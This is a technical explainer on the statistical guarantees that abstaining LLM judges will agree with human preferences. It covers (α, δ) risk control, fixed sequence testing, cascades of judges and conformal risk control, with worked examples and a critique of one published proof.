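# Human-agreement guarantees for AI judges that can abstain: what they promise and what they do not

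## Abstaining AI judges and the claim made for them

An AI judge is a large language model that evaluates text. Most often it does pairwise judging, in which it reads a question and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Developers use these verdicts to rank chatbots on leaderboards and to produce preference data for training new models. People can compare a few thousand pairs of answers, but paying them to compare a million would exceed almost any budget. The AI verdicts only approximate what people would have chosen, and the errors follow patterns. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lists several known biases, including biases toward answers in a certain position, longer answers, and text that resembles the judge's own.

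One remedy is to let the judge abstain when its confidence is low and leave the item to people or a stronger judge. Abstention alone does not ensure any particular level of agreement with people, so several groups have added a statistical guarantee. The best known comes from Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) in *Trust or Escalate*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. They claim that the verdicts a judge does give will agree with people at a rate the user chooses beforehand, for instance 85 percent, whatever model does the judging.

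### The judge, the threshold and the 500 pairs

Suppose a company has a large log of user questions, each with two chatbot answers, and wants to know which answer people would prefer. It pays people to label 500 of these pairs and plans to use an AI judge for the rest.

Each verdict comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The simplest score is the probability that the model assigns to the label it picked, "A" or "B", which software can read from the model's output. Another is a number that the model gives when asked how confident it is. Jung and colleagues propose a third, which they call simulated annotators. They prompt the model several times (five in their main experiments), each time with a few examples of how one human annotator voted, and average the resulting probabilities. Confidence falls when the simulated annotators disagree. Badshah and colleagues instead compute an uncertainty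 score by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. Their method otherwise follows the same logic, except that a verdict counts when its score is low.

The threshold λ is the minimum confidence a verdict needs to count. If λ is 0.87, the company uses every verdict with confidence 0.87 or more and discards the rest. A pair whose verdict passes is an accepted item, and coverage is the share of all pairs that are accepted. Raising λ lowers coverage but should raise agreement with people, provided that the confidence score carries some information about when people would agree with the verdict.

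Guarantees of the kind Jung and colleagues offer do not set a minimum for coverage. A judge that abstains on every pair never disagrees with a human, so it meets the guarantee, and *SCOPE* prescribes abstaining on every pair when no threshold meets the target. To be usable, a judge also needs a confidence score good enough to let it judge many pairs, which the guarantee does not provide.

### Disagreement in the population and in the sample

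The quantity that the guarantee limits is the disagreement rate: the probability that a verdict differs from the human answer, among all the pairs that the judge would accept. In symbols,

R(λ) = P(verdict ≠ reference label, given confidence ≥ λ).

The reference label is the human answer used to decide whether the verdict is right or wrong. It may be a majority vote, as in Jung and colleagues' experiments on summaries, or a single annotator's choice, as in their experiments on chatbot conversations. Whether the label is itself correct is a separate matter. "All the pairs" in the definition means the whole population that the log represents, including pairs nobody will ever label, so the company can only estimate R(λ).

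The estimate is the disagreement rate among accepted pairs in the sample. Say that 300 of the 500 labeled pairs pass the threshold, and the judge disagrees with the annotators on 45 of them. The sample rate is 15 percent, but the population rate may be higher or lower, because a different 500 pairs could have given a different count. If the true rate at this threshold were 17 percent, a sample of 300 accepted pairs would still show 45 or fewer disagreements about one time in five. As Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) explain in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the sample rate is right on average but may understate the true rate on any given set of labeled items.

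The gap matters most when the company picks its threshold by looking at the sample rate, because it will then tend to choose the lowest λ that still looks acceptable. Jung and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-4-turbo as the only judge. On each of 1,000 random splits of the data, they took the lowest threshold that kept the sample rate under the limit, then checked the result on the pairs left out. The judge reached the target agreement in 47.5 percent of runs on summaries and 54.4 percent on chatbot conversations.

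The 500 labeled pairs used to set the threshold are the calibration set. The user also chooses two numbers. The tolerance, α, is the highest disagreement rate the user will accept, so α = 0.15 sets a target of 85 percent agreement. The error level, δ, is the probability the user allows of drawing a calibration set that yields a threshold with a disagreement rate above α. A smaller δ makes such a draw less likely but does not lower the disagreement rate the user has agreed to accept. Jung and colleagues set δ to 0.1 in their experiments, with 500 calibration items in the two larger ones.

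The guarantee is distribution-free, which means that it holds for any population of pairs, easy or hard, whether the judge's errors are spread evenly or clustered, and however its confidence scores are distributed. It still requires the calibration pairs and the new pairs to come from the same source. The weakest usual form of that requirement is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the pairs would not change their joint probabilities, so a new pair could as easily have been one of the 500. Independent random draws from one log are exchangeable. Jung and colleagues assume independent draws, while *SCOPE* assumes only exchangeability. Neither assumption holds if the 500 labeled pairs are coding questions from March and the new pairs are medical questions from June.

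### Two wordings of the promise

Jung and colleagues state their promise informally in the introduction and formally a page later. In both places, the probability that the judge agrees with people, given that it evaluates a pair, is at least 1 − α, but the surrounding text differs.

| Place in the paper | Wording around the inequality | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | It holds "for an unseen instance x" | The new pair x; the calibration set goes unmentioned |
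| Formal statement | It holds "with probability at least 1 − δ" | The new pair inside the inequality, the calibration set outside it |

The formal version contains two probabilities, one nested inside the other. The inner one is the probability that, at the threshold the company has chosen, an accepted verdict on a fresh pair drawn from the log matches the human label. For that threshold it is a fixed number, one minus the disagreement rate, so whether it is at least 0.85 is not a matter of chance.

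The randomness comes from the earlier step of drawing the 500 calibration pairs. A different 500 would have led to a different threshold, and some thresholds meet the target while others miss it. The outer probability, 1 − δ, is taken over these possible calibration sets. This is clear from the proof, where Jung and colleagues bound the probability that the threshold computed from the calibration data has a disagreement rate of at most α. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, which uses a guarantee of the same form for a different task, describes the probability as "over the randomness of the calibration data."

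If a hundred companies each label their own 500 pairs from the same log, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, then on average at most ten of them will get a threshold whose disagreement rate is above 15 percent. A company cannot tell from its own 500 pairs whether it is one of these, and the theorem does not limit how far above 15 percent their disagreement rates can be.

Read literally, the introduction makes a stronger claim than this. If the threshold is already set, the sentence about an unseen instance means that this particular threshold meets the target, which may be false for up to one calibration set in ten. If the probability instead covers both the draw of the 500 pairs and the draw of the new one, good and bad calibration sets average out, but the theorem still does not guarantee level α. In the worst case it allows, the judges at nine companies in ten disagree with people exactly 15 percent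 of the time and the tenth company's judge always disagrees, so the average disagreement rate across companies is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 1, or 23.5 percent. Nobody expects a real judge to behave so badly, but the theorem alone does not rule it out.

The informal sentence in the introduction omits δ, which Jung and colleagues supply soon afterward, but a hurried reader is more likely to remember the informal version. The overview figure in the conference submission of *Trust or Escalate* has a third wording, P(model-human agreement ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ. This includes both α and δ but omits the condition that the judge has evaluated the item, so a reader could think the 85 percent covers every pair in the log, including those on which the judge abstained.

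### Why raw confidence is not enough

The company would not need this procedure if confidence scores matched how often people agree with the judge. If people agreed with 90 percent of the verdicts that had confidence 0.9, and so on for every other value, the company could set λ to 0.85, accept every verdict above it, and be sure of at least 85 percent agreement without labeling any pairs.

The usual measure of how far a score falls short of this ideal is the expected calibration error. One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the actual rate of agreement, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more. For a judge measured against human labels, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the formula

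ECE = Σ_b (|B_b| / n) · |acc(B_b) − conf(B_b)|,

where B_b is the b-th bin, n the number of items, acc the share of the bin on which judge and people agree, and conf the bin's mean confidence. Zero is perfect. The absolute value hides the direction of the error, so a large figure could in principle come from a judge with too little confidence as well as from one with too much.

Jung and colleagues found that 2024 models were substantially overconfident as judges. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the majority of annotators on 72.4 percent of pairs. Its expected calibration error was 0.217 when they took its confidence from the model's probabilities and 0.215 when they asked the model for a number. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 0.94. Weaker judges had larger errors on the same benchmark, near 0.3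 for GPT-3.5-turbo and near 0.4 for Mistral-7B. Using simulated annotators reduced GPT-4-turbo's error to 0.095, which is still nearly ten percentage points.

When Jung and colleagues trusted the raw score, the judge often missed its target. They set λ equal to the target agreement, as if GPT-4-turbo's confidence were exact, and again ran 1,000 random splits. On summaries, with a target of 90 percent, the judge accepted 89.6 percent of the pairs and met the target in 42 percent of runs. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85 percent, it accepted 95.2 percent and met the target in only one of the 1,000 runs.

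Later models still have the problem, though the evidence is less direct. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 models for their confidence on JudgeBench, a set of 350 hard pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Calibration errors ranged from about 12 points for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1-0528 to 74 for Mistral-Nemo, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 18 and GPT-4.1 at 26. These figures compare confidence with correctness, so they are weak evidence about agreement with human taste. Several models scored well below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests that the way the test counts correct answers accounts for part of the calibration error. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 as the judge and found an average error per bin of 0.27 for token probabilities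 and 0.12 when the prompt asked for the probability that one answer beats the other. His reference labels were the dataset's own scores, which he took as given.

*SCOPE* is the closer comparison for human preferences. Badshah and colleagues tested open-weight judges of four sizes on Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by chatbot users, and applied a fixed cutoff to the raw scores with a target of at most 10 percent disagreement. Actual disagreement ranged from 14.5 to 22.4 percent. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the largest judge, Llama-3.1-70B, stayed within the limit at 9.4 percent. A user without labeled data cannot tell whether the cutoff will keep disagreement within the target.

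Labeled pairs can correct for this sort of overconfidence, because only the level of the scores is wrong. If a stated 0.97 corresponds to 85 percent agreement, the company can learn that from its 500 pairs and set the threshold at 0.97. Errors in the order of the scores are harder to correct. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, plotted agreement against confidence for a GPT-4 judge and found that agreement did not always rise with confidence, even with simulated annotators. When it does not, a stricter threshold can lower agreement, and the procedure of Jung and colleagues relies on this being rare.

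### What a guarantee might promise instead

Researchers who agree that a judge's raw confidence needs correcting disagree about which guarantee to offer. Jung and colleagues guarantee that, over the random choice of the 500 pairs the company labels, the chance of getting a bad threshold is at most δ. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* gives the same kind of guarantee for factual questions, where the judge marks a single answer true or false and can search the web before abstaining.

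*SCOPE* guarantees, without a δ, that the expected number of wrong accepted verdicts is at most α times the expected number of accepted verdicts. Both expectations are taken over the calibration set and the new item together, so the error rate may exceed α for a particular calibration set as long as others make up for it. Badshah and colleagues argue that this guarantee lets the judge accept more pairs, since methods of the first kind tend to reject a large share of them to be safe.

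Other methods promise something different from an agreement rate among accepted verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, let the judge score everything, use human labels to estimate how often it errs in each direction, then correct the overall evaluation score and put a confidence interval around it. This suits a company that wants to know how good its chatbot is overall and does not need to rely on any single verdict. For judges that give ratings, there are intervals for the rating itself, which *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) credits to Sheng and colleagues. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) objects that existing guarantees cover only comparisons of two answers. The true-or-false verdicts of *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* are an exception, but neither of the two main guarantees, as they stand,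 helps a company that wants its judge to pick the best of five answers.

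## The case for a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets

The company with the chatbot log pays for its 500 labels once and uses them to set one threshold, which it then applies to perhaps a million pairs. If the judge happened to agree with humans more often on those 500 pairs than it usually does, the threshold is too low for all million verdicts, and no later step corrects the error. Other companies may have drawn better samples, but that does not help this one.

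Jung and colleagues base their case on the objection that earlier methods control the risk only "in expectation over calibration sets". Suppose half of all possible calibration sets led to a disagreement rate of 5 percent and the other half to 15 percent. The average would be 10 percent, but a company that asked for 10 percent would have an even chance of getting 15. Someone who has a single threshold would rather keep δ, the share of calibration sets that lead to a rate above the target, small. It cannot be zero unless the judge abstains on everything, because some samples of 500 will be misleading no matter what method is used.

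### Where the method comes from

Statisticians have made guarantees of this kind since the 1940s, when they began to construct tolerance regions, sets that cover a chosen fraction of a population. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues trace their work in *Learn then Test* (2022) back to these regions. Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the idea to neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), with a procedure called selection with guaranteed risk for classifiers that may decline to answer. An abstaining judge is in almost exactly the same position, and Jung and colleagues say that their procedure resembles Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

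Bates and colleagues generalized the approach in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), where the error could be something other than a wrong label. Their method needed the risk to move in one direction as the threshold moved. *Learn then Test* removed that restriction by treating the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate λ, the hypothesis to knock down is that the threshold is bad, meaning R(λ) > α. Evidence strong enough to reject that hypothesis certifies the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues define the goal as

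P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where λ̂ is the threshold computed from the calibration data. This is the (α, δ) guarantee. Jung and colleagues took over the goal and the testing approach and applied them to disagreement with people.

### From a count of disagreements to a bound

Take one threshold λ, fixed before anyone looks at the labels. Of the 500 labeled pairs, n have confidence λ or more, and the judge disagrees with the human label on k of those. If the pairs are independent draws from the log, each accepted pair is a disagreement with probability R(λ), so the count follows a binomial distribution. Writing R for R(λ), the chance of seeing k or fewer disagreements is

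P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) = Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) · R^i · (1 − R)^{n−i}.

This probability falls as R rises, since a worse judge is less likely to produce a small count. The upper bound R⁺ is the largest R for which the probability is at least δ, so at any higher rate a count as low as the one observed would have a probability below δ. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound.

The bound fails only if it is below the true disagreement rate R, which happens when the observed number of disagreements k is so low that P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) is less than δ. Let k₀ be the largest such count. The bound then fails exactly when the sample has k₀ or fewer disagreements, and by the definition of k₀ the chance of that is less than δ. This holds regardless of why or where the judge errs, but it requires independent draws, because the number of disagreements among exchangeable pairs need not be binomial.

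In practice the company can skip R⁺ and compute a single number, the p-value:

p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k).

The p-value p is the probability that a judge whose disagreement rate was exactly α would show k or fewer disagreements. The threshold passes if p ≤ δ, which is equivalent to the bound R⁺ being at most α. With 5 disagreements among 100 accepted pairs and α = δ = 0.10, p is 0.058 and R⁺ is about 9.1 percent, so the threshold passes. This calculation is exact because a verdict either matches the label or does not. *Learn then Test* uses a general-purpose p-value that has to work for any loss between 0 and 1. For the same count, that p-value is 0.16, and the threshold would fail.

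Under this formula, a small number of accepted pairs can be enough. With no disagreements, p is (1 − α)ⁿ, and for α = δ = 0.10 it first drops below 0.10 at n = 22. One disagreement raises the number needed to 38, and two raise it to 52. A company worried about unlucky calibration sets can choose a stricter δ: with no disagreements, lowering the chance of a bad threshold from 10 percent to 1 percent takes 44 accepted pairs instead of 22.

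### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Each test checks one threshold, but the company wants the lowest threshold that is safe. If it tests many and keeps whichever passes, an unsafe threshold is more likely to pass by chance. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of tests. Jung and colleagues consider that too conservative when there are many candidates, and they use fixed sequence testing instead. The company lists its thresholds from highest to lowest before it sees the labels, tests each in that order at the full level δ, and stops at the first that fails. It keeps the last one that passed.

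Suppose the company sets α = δ = 0.10, labels 500 pairs, and lists four thresholds.

| Threshold λ | Accepted | Disagreements | Sample rate | p-value | On its own | In fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 0.080 | passes | passes |
| 0.90 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 0.058 | passes | passes, and is kept |
| 0.80 | 200 | 15 | 7.5% | 0.14 | fails | fails, testing stops |
| 0.70 | 300 | 22 | 7.3% | 0.07 | passes | not tested |

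The company ends up with λ = 0.90 and a judge that accepts 100 of the 500 pairs, or 20 percent. The 0.80 threshold fails even though its sample disagreement rate is under the limit, because a judge with a true rate of 10 percent would show 15 or fewer disagreements in 200 about one time in seven, and the company asked for no more than one in ten. At 0.70 the sample rate is slightly lower and the sample is larger, so that threshold would have passed if the company had tested it alone, with coverage of 60 percent. The company may not use it now because 0.80 failed. Jung and colleagues describe the rule loosely, as stopping "at the last time" the bound is below the target, which someone could read as allowing 0.70. Their formula is stricter and requires every higher threshold to have passed as well.

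One annotator's vote on one pair can change the result substantially. With 14 disagreements at 0.80 instead of 15, the p-value would have been about 0.093, testing would have continued, and the company could have reached 0.70 and three times the coverage. Bonferroni would still have done worse on these numbers, because each of the four tests would need a p-value of at most 0.025, and none has one.

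The choice of list matters too. A company that had listed only 0.90 and 0.70 beforehand would have passed both and legitimately ended at 60 percent coverage. Dropping 0.80 after seeing it fail would not be legitimate, because the list would then depend on the labels.

The starting threshold also affects the result. Jung and colleagues suggest starting at a value such as 0.999, but a threshold that high may accept fewer than 22 of the 500 labeled pairs. It then fails even if the judge agrees with humans on every accepted pair, and the judge abstains on everything. Their formula, read literally, covers every threshold up to 1, including those that accept no labeled pairs and so can never pass, so using it always requires some choice of starting point. If the starting threshold accepts 25 pairs and the judge's true disagreement rate among them is 2 percent, the test still has a 40 percent chance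 of ending there with nothing accepted, because a single disagreement is enough to fail it. Starting too low is just as risky. A company that began at 0.80 in the table would have failed at once and never learned that 0.90 was safe.

The company can avoid most of this, since it already has a large log of unlabeled pairs. It can run the judge on a few thousand of them and use the confidence scores to set the first threshold where about one pair in ten passes. That should put around 50 labeled pairs above the threshold. The choice uses no human labels, so the proof still holds. If a company is unsure where to start, Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points, provided δ is divided among them. With starts at 0.95 and 0.70 in the table, each would have to reach 0.05, and neither does.

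### The step missing from the proof

Jung and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that a threshold chosen this way meets the target agreement with probability at least 1 − δ. In the proof, they fix a threshold λ and derive, much as above, that P(R(λ) ≤ R⁺(λ)) ≥ 1 − δ, which is correct for any λ fixed in advance. In the last line, they replace λ with λ̂, the threshold the procedure selected. Since R⁺(λ̂) ≤ α by construction, they conclude that P(R(λ̂) ≤ R⁺(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

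That last step does not follow. The procedure picks λ̂ because the bound there came out low, and it uses the same labels that determine R⁺. A bound that is reliable at each fixed threshold need not be reliable at a threshold chosen this way. The proof also never uses the order of testing, so it would apply equally to a company that tested all four thresholds in the table and took 0.70 because it passed. For that company the conclusion can be false, since every bad threshold it tests is another chance to pass by luck. Jung and colleagues kept the same final line in the version they submitted for conference review.

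The theorem is still true. Which thresholds on the list are bad depends on the population, not on the 500 labels. If none is bad, the company cannot choose a bad one. Otherwise, let λ* be the first bad threshold in the order of testing. Because testing stops at the first failure, the company can choose a bad threshold only if λ* passes. Since λ* is fixed and R(λ*) > α, it passes with probability at most δ. The company therefore chooses a bad threshold with probability at most δ.

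Using the table's numbers, suppose the true disagreement rate is safely low at 0.95 and 0.90 but 11 percent at 0.80, making 0.80 the first bad threshold. The company would wrongly pass it only if it saw 14 or fewer disagreements among 200 accepted pairs, which happens about 4 percent of the time when the true rate is 11 percent. This chance of error stays the same even if 0.70 is also bad, because the company reaches 0.70 only if 0.80 passes.

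Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this result as a proposition about the family-wise error rate, the probability of certifying at least one bad threshold. When thresholds are tested in a fixed sequence, this rate equals the probability that the first bad threshold passes. They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes is safe. The company can therefore look at its data afterward and choose a stricter passing threshold, such as 0.95, without losing the guarantee.

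### Whether agreement has to rise with confidence

The repaired argument does not require higher confidence to go with lower disagreement. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that any order of thresholds gives valid error control if it is fixed without looking at the calibration data, and that the order affects only how many good thresholds the procedure can find. Suppose the confidence score were a random number unrelated to the pair, and the judge disagreed with people 27.6 percent of the time, as GPT-4-turbo did on AlpacaEval. Every threshold would then have that same disagreement rate, which is too high for α = 0.10. A first threshold that accepted 40 labeled pairs would pass only with at most one disagreement, which would happen in roughly one calibration set in 25,000. The company would almost always abstain on everything, and the guarantee would still hold.

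A useless order therefore reduces coverage. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 20 percent of pairs with confidence above 0.95 but on only 5 percent of all pairs above 0.80. The test at 0.95 almost always fails, and the company then stops before it reaches 0.80, which would have served it well.

The theorem does not require confidence to be monotonic with respect to disagreement, though a near-monotonic measure is advisable if the judge is to accept a useful number of pairs. Jin and colleagues, however, describe the guarantee as "relying on the assumption" of monotonicity, and call this a structural vulnerability because the assumption is empirical and can fail on new data. Jung and colleagues invited this reading. They write that the nearly monotonic risk "allows us" to use fixed sequence testing, and that the guarantee holds for any "(near-monotonic)" confidence measure.

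To remedy this, Jin and colleagues propose a better confidence score. They train a small neural network to rank pairs on which the judge agrees with people above pairs on which it does not. The network's inputs are the judge's probabilities under many prompts, one for every subset of the examples attributed to each simulated annotator. With five annotators and five examples each, this takes 155 prompts per pair, compared with five for ordinary simulated annotators. They also used about 3,000 additional training examples for each dataset. They prove a bound on how often the network misranks pairs it has not seen. This supports the claim that the ranking will carry over to new data, but it does not directly bound the disagreement rate among accepted verdicts.

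They then used the score in two cascades, sequences of judges that start with a small model and pass uncertain pairs to larger ones. One went from Llama3-8B to Qwen2.5-72B to GPT-OSS-120B, and the other from Mistral-7B to Llama3-70B to GPT-OSS-120B. The target was 85 percent agreement, with δ = 0.1, 500 calibration pairs and 1,000 random splits of each dataset. A run succeeded if agreement on the held-out pairs reached the target.

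| Cascade | Dataset | Token probability | Simulated annotators | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with Llama3-8B | AlpacaEval | 86.9% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| | HH-RLHF | 0.0% | 46.9% | 51.6% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 87.1% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| | TL;DR | 74.9% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| Starts with Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval | 64.7% | 72.8% | 82.1% |
| | HH-RLHF | 0.0% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 72.3% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
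| | TL;DR | 59.6% | 59.0% | 64.3% |

*Share of runs that reached 85 percent agreement, as reported by Jin and colleagues. HH-RLHF is a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and TL;DR is a set of summaries.*

The learned score had the highest success rate in all eight rows. It also had higher coverage than simulated annotators in seven rows and equal coverage in the eighth, as one would expect from a better ordering. But its success rate reached the promised 90 percent in only two rows, the same two as simulated annotators.

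The guarantee holds even when confidence is not monotonic, so the low numbers need another explanation. As argued above, a correct fixed sequence test on independent draws keeps the true rate within the limit in at least 90 percent of runs, whatever the score. The measured success can be lower because the held-out pairs are themselves a sample, and a threshold with a true rate just inside the limit will sometimes appear to be outside it. But that should happen no more than about half the time, so even an unfavorable case should give a success rate somewhere above 40 percent. Two of the entries are exactly zero, and the judges in those runs accepted 58.6 and 72.3 percent of the pairs on average, so the zeros do not come from judges that abstained on everything.

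Something other than the shape of the confidence curve must have caused the failures. Perhaps the program continued past a failed threshold, or the calibration and held-out pairs differed in some way that a random split should have prevented. Using one calibration set for several judges, discussed below, also departs from the simple theorem, but it seems unlikely to cause a failure in all 1,000 runs. The experiment is decent evidence that a better-ordered score lets a judge accept more pairs, but poor evidence that the guarantee depends on order.

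Monotonicity gets harder to achieve when the judge chooses among more than two answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* measures the share of threshold pairs in which the stricter threshold has lower agreement than the looser one, so 0 means perfect order and about 0.5 means none. For Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, the figure was 0.24 with five candidate answers and 0.46 with twenty. The paper's method first cuts the candidates to a shortlist that contains the human favorite with probability at least 1 − α, then picks one answer from the shortlist or abstains. The figures at both stages were 0.08 or lower. The paper justifies this design by saying that monotonic order is "needed for valid guarantees", but its theorem for the second stage lists no such condition.

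Combining the stages does require a monotonicity assumption. The shortlist guarantee covers all questions, but the final guarantee covers only the accepted ones. If the shortlist misses the human favorite on 10 percent of all questions and the judge accepts half of the questions, all the misses could fall in the accepted half, making its miss rate 20 percent. The combined guarantee rules this out by assuming that misses become rarer among accepted questions as the threshold rises. Its validity depends on that assumption, so a user would have to check it on data.

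### Several judges in a row

Jung and colleagues' original proposal included the cascade, which abstains only if the last model's confidence is also too low. On summaries, with a 90 percent agreement target, a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo accepted 55.7 percent of pairs, and the two cheaper models gave more than half of the accepted verdicts.

Each judge needs its own threshold. The company calibrates the first judge on all 500 pairs, removes the pairs it accepts, calibrates the second judge on the remainder, and so on. Each judge's disagreement rate is measured on the pairs that reach it and that it accepts. With three judges, each test uses an error level of δ/3, so each judge's rate exceeds α with probability at most δ/3. The cascade's overall rate is an average of the three rates, weighted by each judge's share of the accepted pairs. An average cannot exceed its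 largest member, so the overall rate can be above α only if at least one judge's rate is. The probability of that is at most 3 × δ/3 = δ.

Splitting δ makes each test harder to pass. At α = 0.10 and an error level of 0.033, a judge with a perfect record needs 33 accepted pairs to pass instead of 22. The counts in the first row of the worked table, with a p-value of 0.080, would fail. Later judges also have fewer labeled pairs, and these are the pairs that were hard for earlier judges.

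The proof requires each judge's threshold to be bad with probability at most δ/3. For the first judge, this follows from the theorem. For the second, Jung and colleagues assert it because they calibrate on the pairs the first judge left over. That would be enough if the first threshold had been fixed in advance, since the leftover pairs would then be independent draws from the part of the log that the first judge abstains on. But the first threshold was chosen using the same 500 labels, and it determines which pairs are left over.

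The worked table shows how this could matter, setting aside the smaller error level. The first judge's threshold ended at 0.90 because 0.80 failed, which left 400 pairs for the second judge. The first judge's confidence was between 0.80 and 0.90 on 100 of these pairs, and it disagreed with people on ten of them. If it had disagreed on nine, 0.80 would have passed and the 100 pairs would have stayed with the first judge. So these pairs are in the second judge's sample partly because the first judge did badly on them, and they are not a fair draw. The other 300, with confidence below 0.80, did not affect the decision and are still a fair draw from that part of the log.

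The direction of the error depends on whether the two judges make the same mistakes. If the second judge tends to be wrong on the same pairs as the first, the sample makes it look worse than it is, and the guarantee is, if anything, conservative. This case seems more likely, since models share biases and some pairs are hard for everyone. If the second judge tends to be right where the first is wrong, the sample makes it look better than it is, and the chance of a bad second threshold could exceed δ/3. Adding up the error over every threshold the first judge might have ended on would give a valid bound, but with ten possible thresholds that bound would be ten times δ/3, or 33 percent at δ = 0.1, which is too loose to be of much use. In the summary experiment, the cascade reached its target in 90.8 percent of random splits, so any excess there was small.

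A small change to the procedure repairs the proof. The company calibrates the second judge only on the 300 pairs below 0.80, the first threshold to fail, and sends it only new pairs below that value. New pairs between 0.80 and 0.90 go to people. Given where the first test stopped, the 300 pairs are independent draws from the same population as the pairs the second judge will see, so the theorem applies to it unchanged. The same change works for the third judge. Closely spaced thresholds keep the range that goes to people narrow. A company with enough labels could instead calibrate each judge on a separate batch. *Localize-Then-Decide* also uses one calibration set twice, first to fix the length of the shortlist and then to set the threshold for picking from it. Separate batches would remove the problem there too.

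## The case for a guarantee that holds on average

If a company labels 500 pairs only once, it has good reason to worry about a bad sample. But if it labels 500 fresh pairs every week, because its chatbots and its users' questions keep changing, it sets 52 thresholds a year, some too loose and some too strict. The quality of its leaderboard or training data depends on the total number of wrong verdicts (those that disagree with the reference label), so good weeks offset bad ones. A guarantee that protects against each separate bad sample is less useful to this company, and it reduces coverage every week.

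The Clopper–Pearson test is considerably stricter than the rule that SCOPE uses to control the average. With α = δ = 0.10 and 200 accepted pairs, the test allows 14 disagreements and SCOPE's rule allows 19. With no disagreements, the test requires 22 accepted pairs and SCOPE's rule requires 10.

*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) compares the same two approaches on factual question answering, where a model answers or abstains. It measures the share of a model's correct answers that each method keeps, over 500 random splits of 8,000 trivia questions. At a 10 percent error limit, Qwen2.5-3B kept 52 percent of its correct answers under the Clopper–Pearson bound and 60 percent under the average rule. At a 5 percent limit, the figures for Qwen2.5-14B were 62 and 72 percent. The gap disappeared for a stronger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which kept over 99 percent under both methods.

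A guarantee on the average would also ensure that a few very bad calibration sets don't push the average error rate above α. But all of this depends on which average the method controls.

### Joint, batch and pooled rates

Suppose the company sets α = 0.10 and has 10,000 new pairs to judge each week. In 26 weeks of the year, no threshold passes and the judge abstains on every pair. In each of the other 26 weeks, the judge accepts 5,000 pairs and gets 1,000 of them wrong. The company can average its errors over the year in three ways.

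| Name | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rate | The chance that a pair is accepted and wrong | 26,000 wrong verdicts out of 520,000 pairs | 5% |
| Batch rate | The wrong share of a week's accepted verdicts, counted as zero when there are none, averaged over weeks | (26 × 20% + 26 × 0%) ÷ 52 | 10% |
| Pooled rate | The chance that a verdict is wrong, given that the judge accepted the pair | 26,000 wrong verdicts out of 130,000 accepted | 20% |

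In the same year, the joint rate and the batch rate are both within a 10 percent limit, but the pooled rate is twice that limit. Someone who uses the accepted verdicts, and never sees the weeks in which the judge abstained on every item, experiences the pooled rate.

The batch rate and the pooled rate can also differ without silent weeks. If the judge accepted 1,000 pairs with 2 percent wrong in half of the weeks, and 9,000 pairs with 18 percent wrong in the other half, the batch rate would again be 10 percent, because each week counts equally. The pooled rate would be 16.4 percent, because most of the accepted verdicts come from the weeks with the higher error rate.

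### Conformal risk control limits the joint rate

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that treat a new item as one more draw from the same pool as the labeled ones. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends its guarantee from the chance of a miss to the average of any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. A natural loss for an abstaining judge is 1 if the judge accepts the pair and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. This loss meets the condition because a stricter threshold can turn a 1 into a 0 by making the judge abstain, but can never turn a 0 into a 1. The average of this loss is the joint rate.

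The proof has two steps. The first considers the 500 labeled pairs together with one new pair, as if all 501 labels were known. Let λ′ be the lowest threshold at which pairs that are both accepted and wrong make up at most a share α of the 501. The order of the pairs does not affect λ′, so the new pair is equally likely to be any of them, and its expected loss at λ′ is at most α.

The company cannot compute λ′ because it lacks the new label. Instead, it counts the new pair as accepted and wrong, and takes the lowest threshold at which (k + 1)/501 ≤ α, where k is the number of accepted and wrong pairs among the 500. This threshold is at least as strict as λ′. Since a stricter threshold never raises the loss, the limit that holds at λ′ also holds at the company's threshold.

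The method keeps the average loss only slightly below the limit α. Under some continuity conditions, the average loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), which for 500 labels is within half a percentage point of the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10 percent on the average share of tumor that the model missed. The measured average over 1,000 random splits was 9.87 percent.

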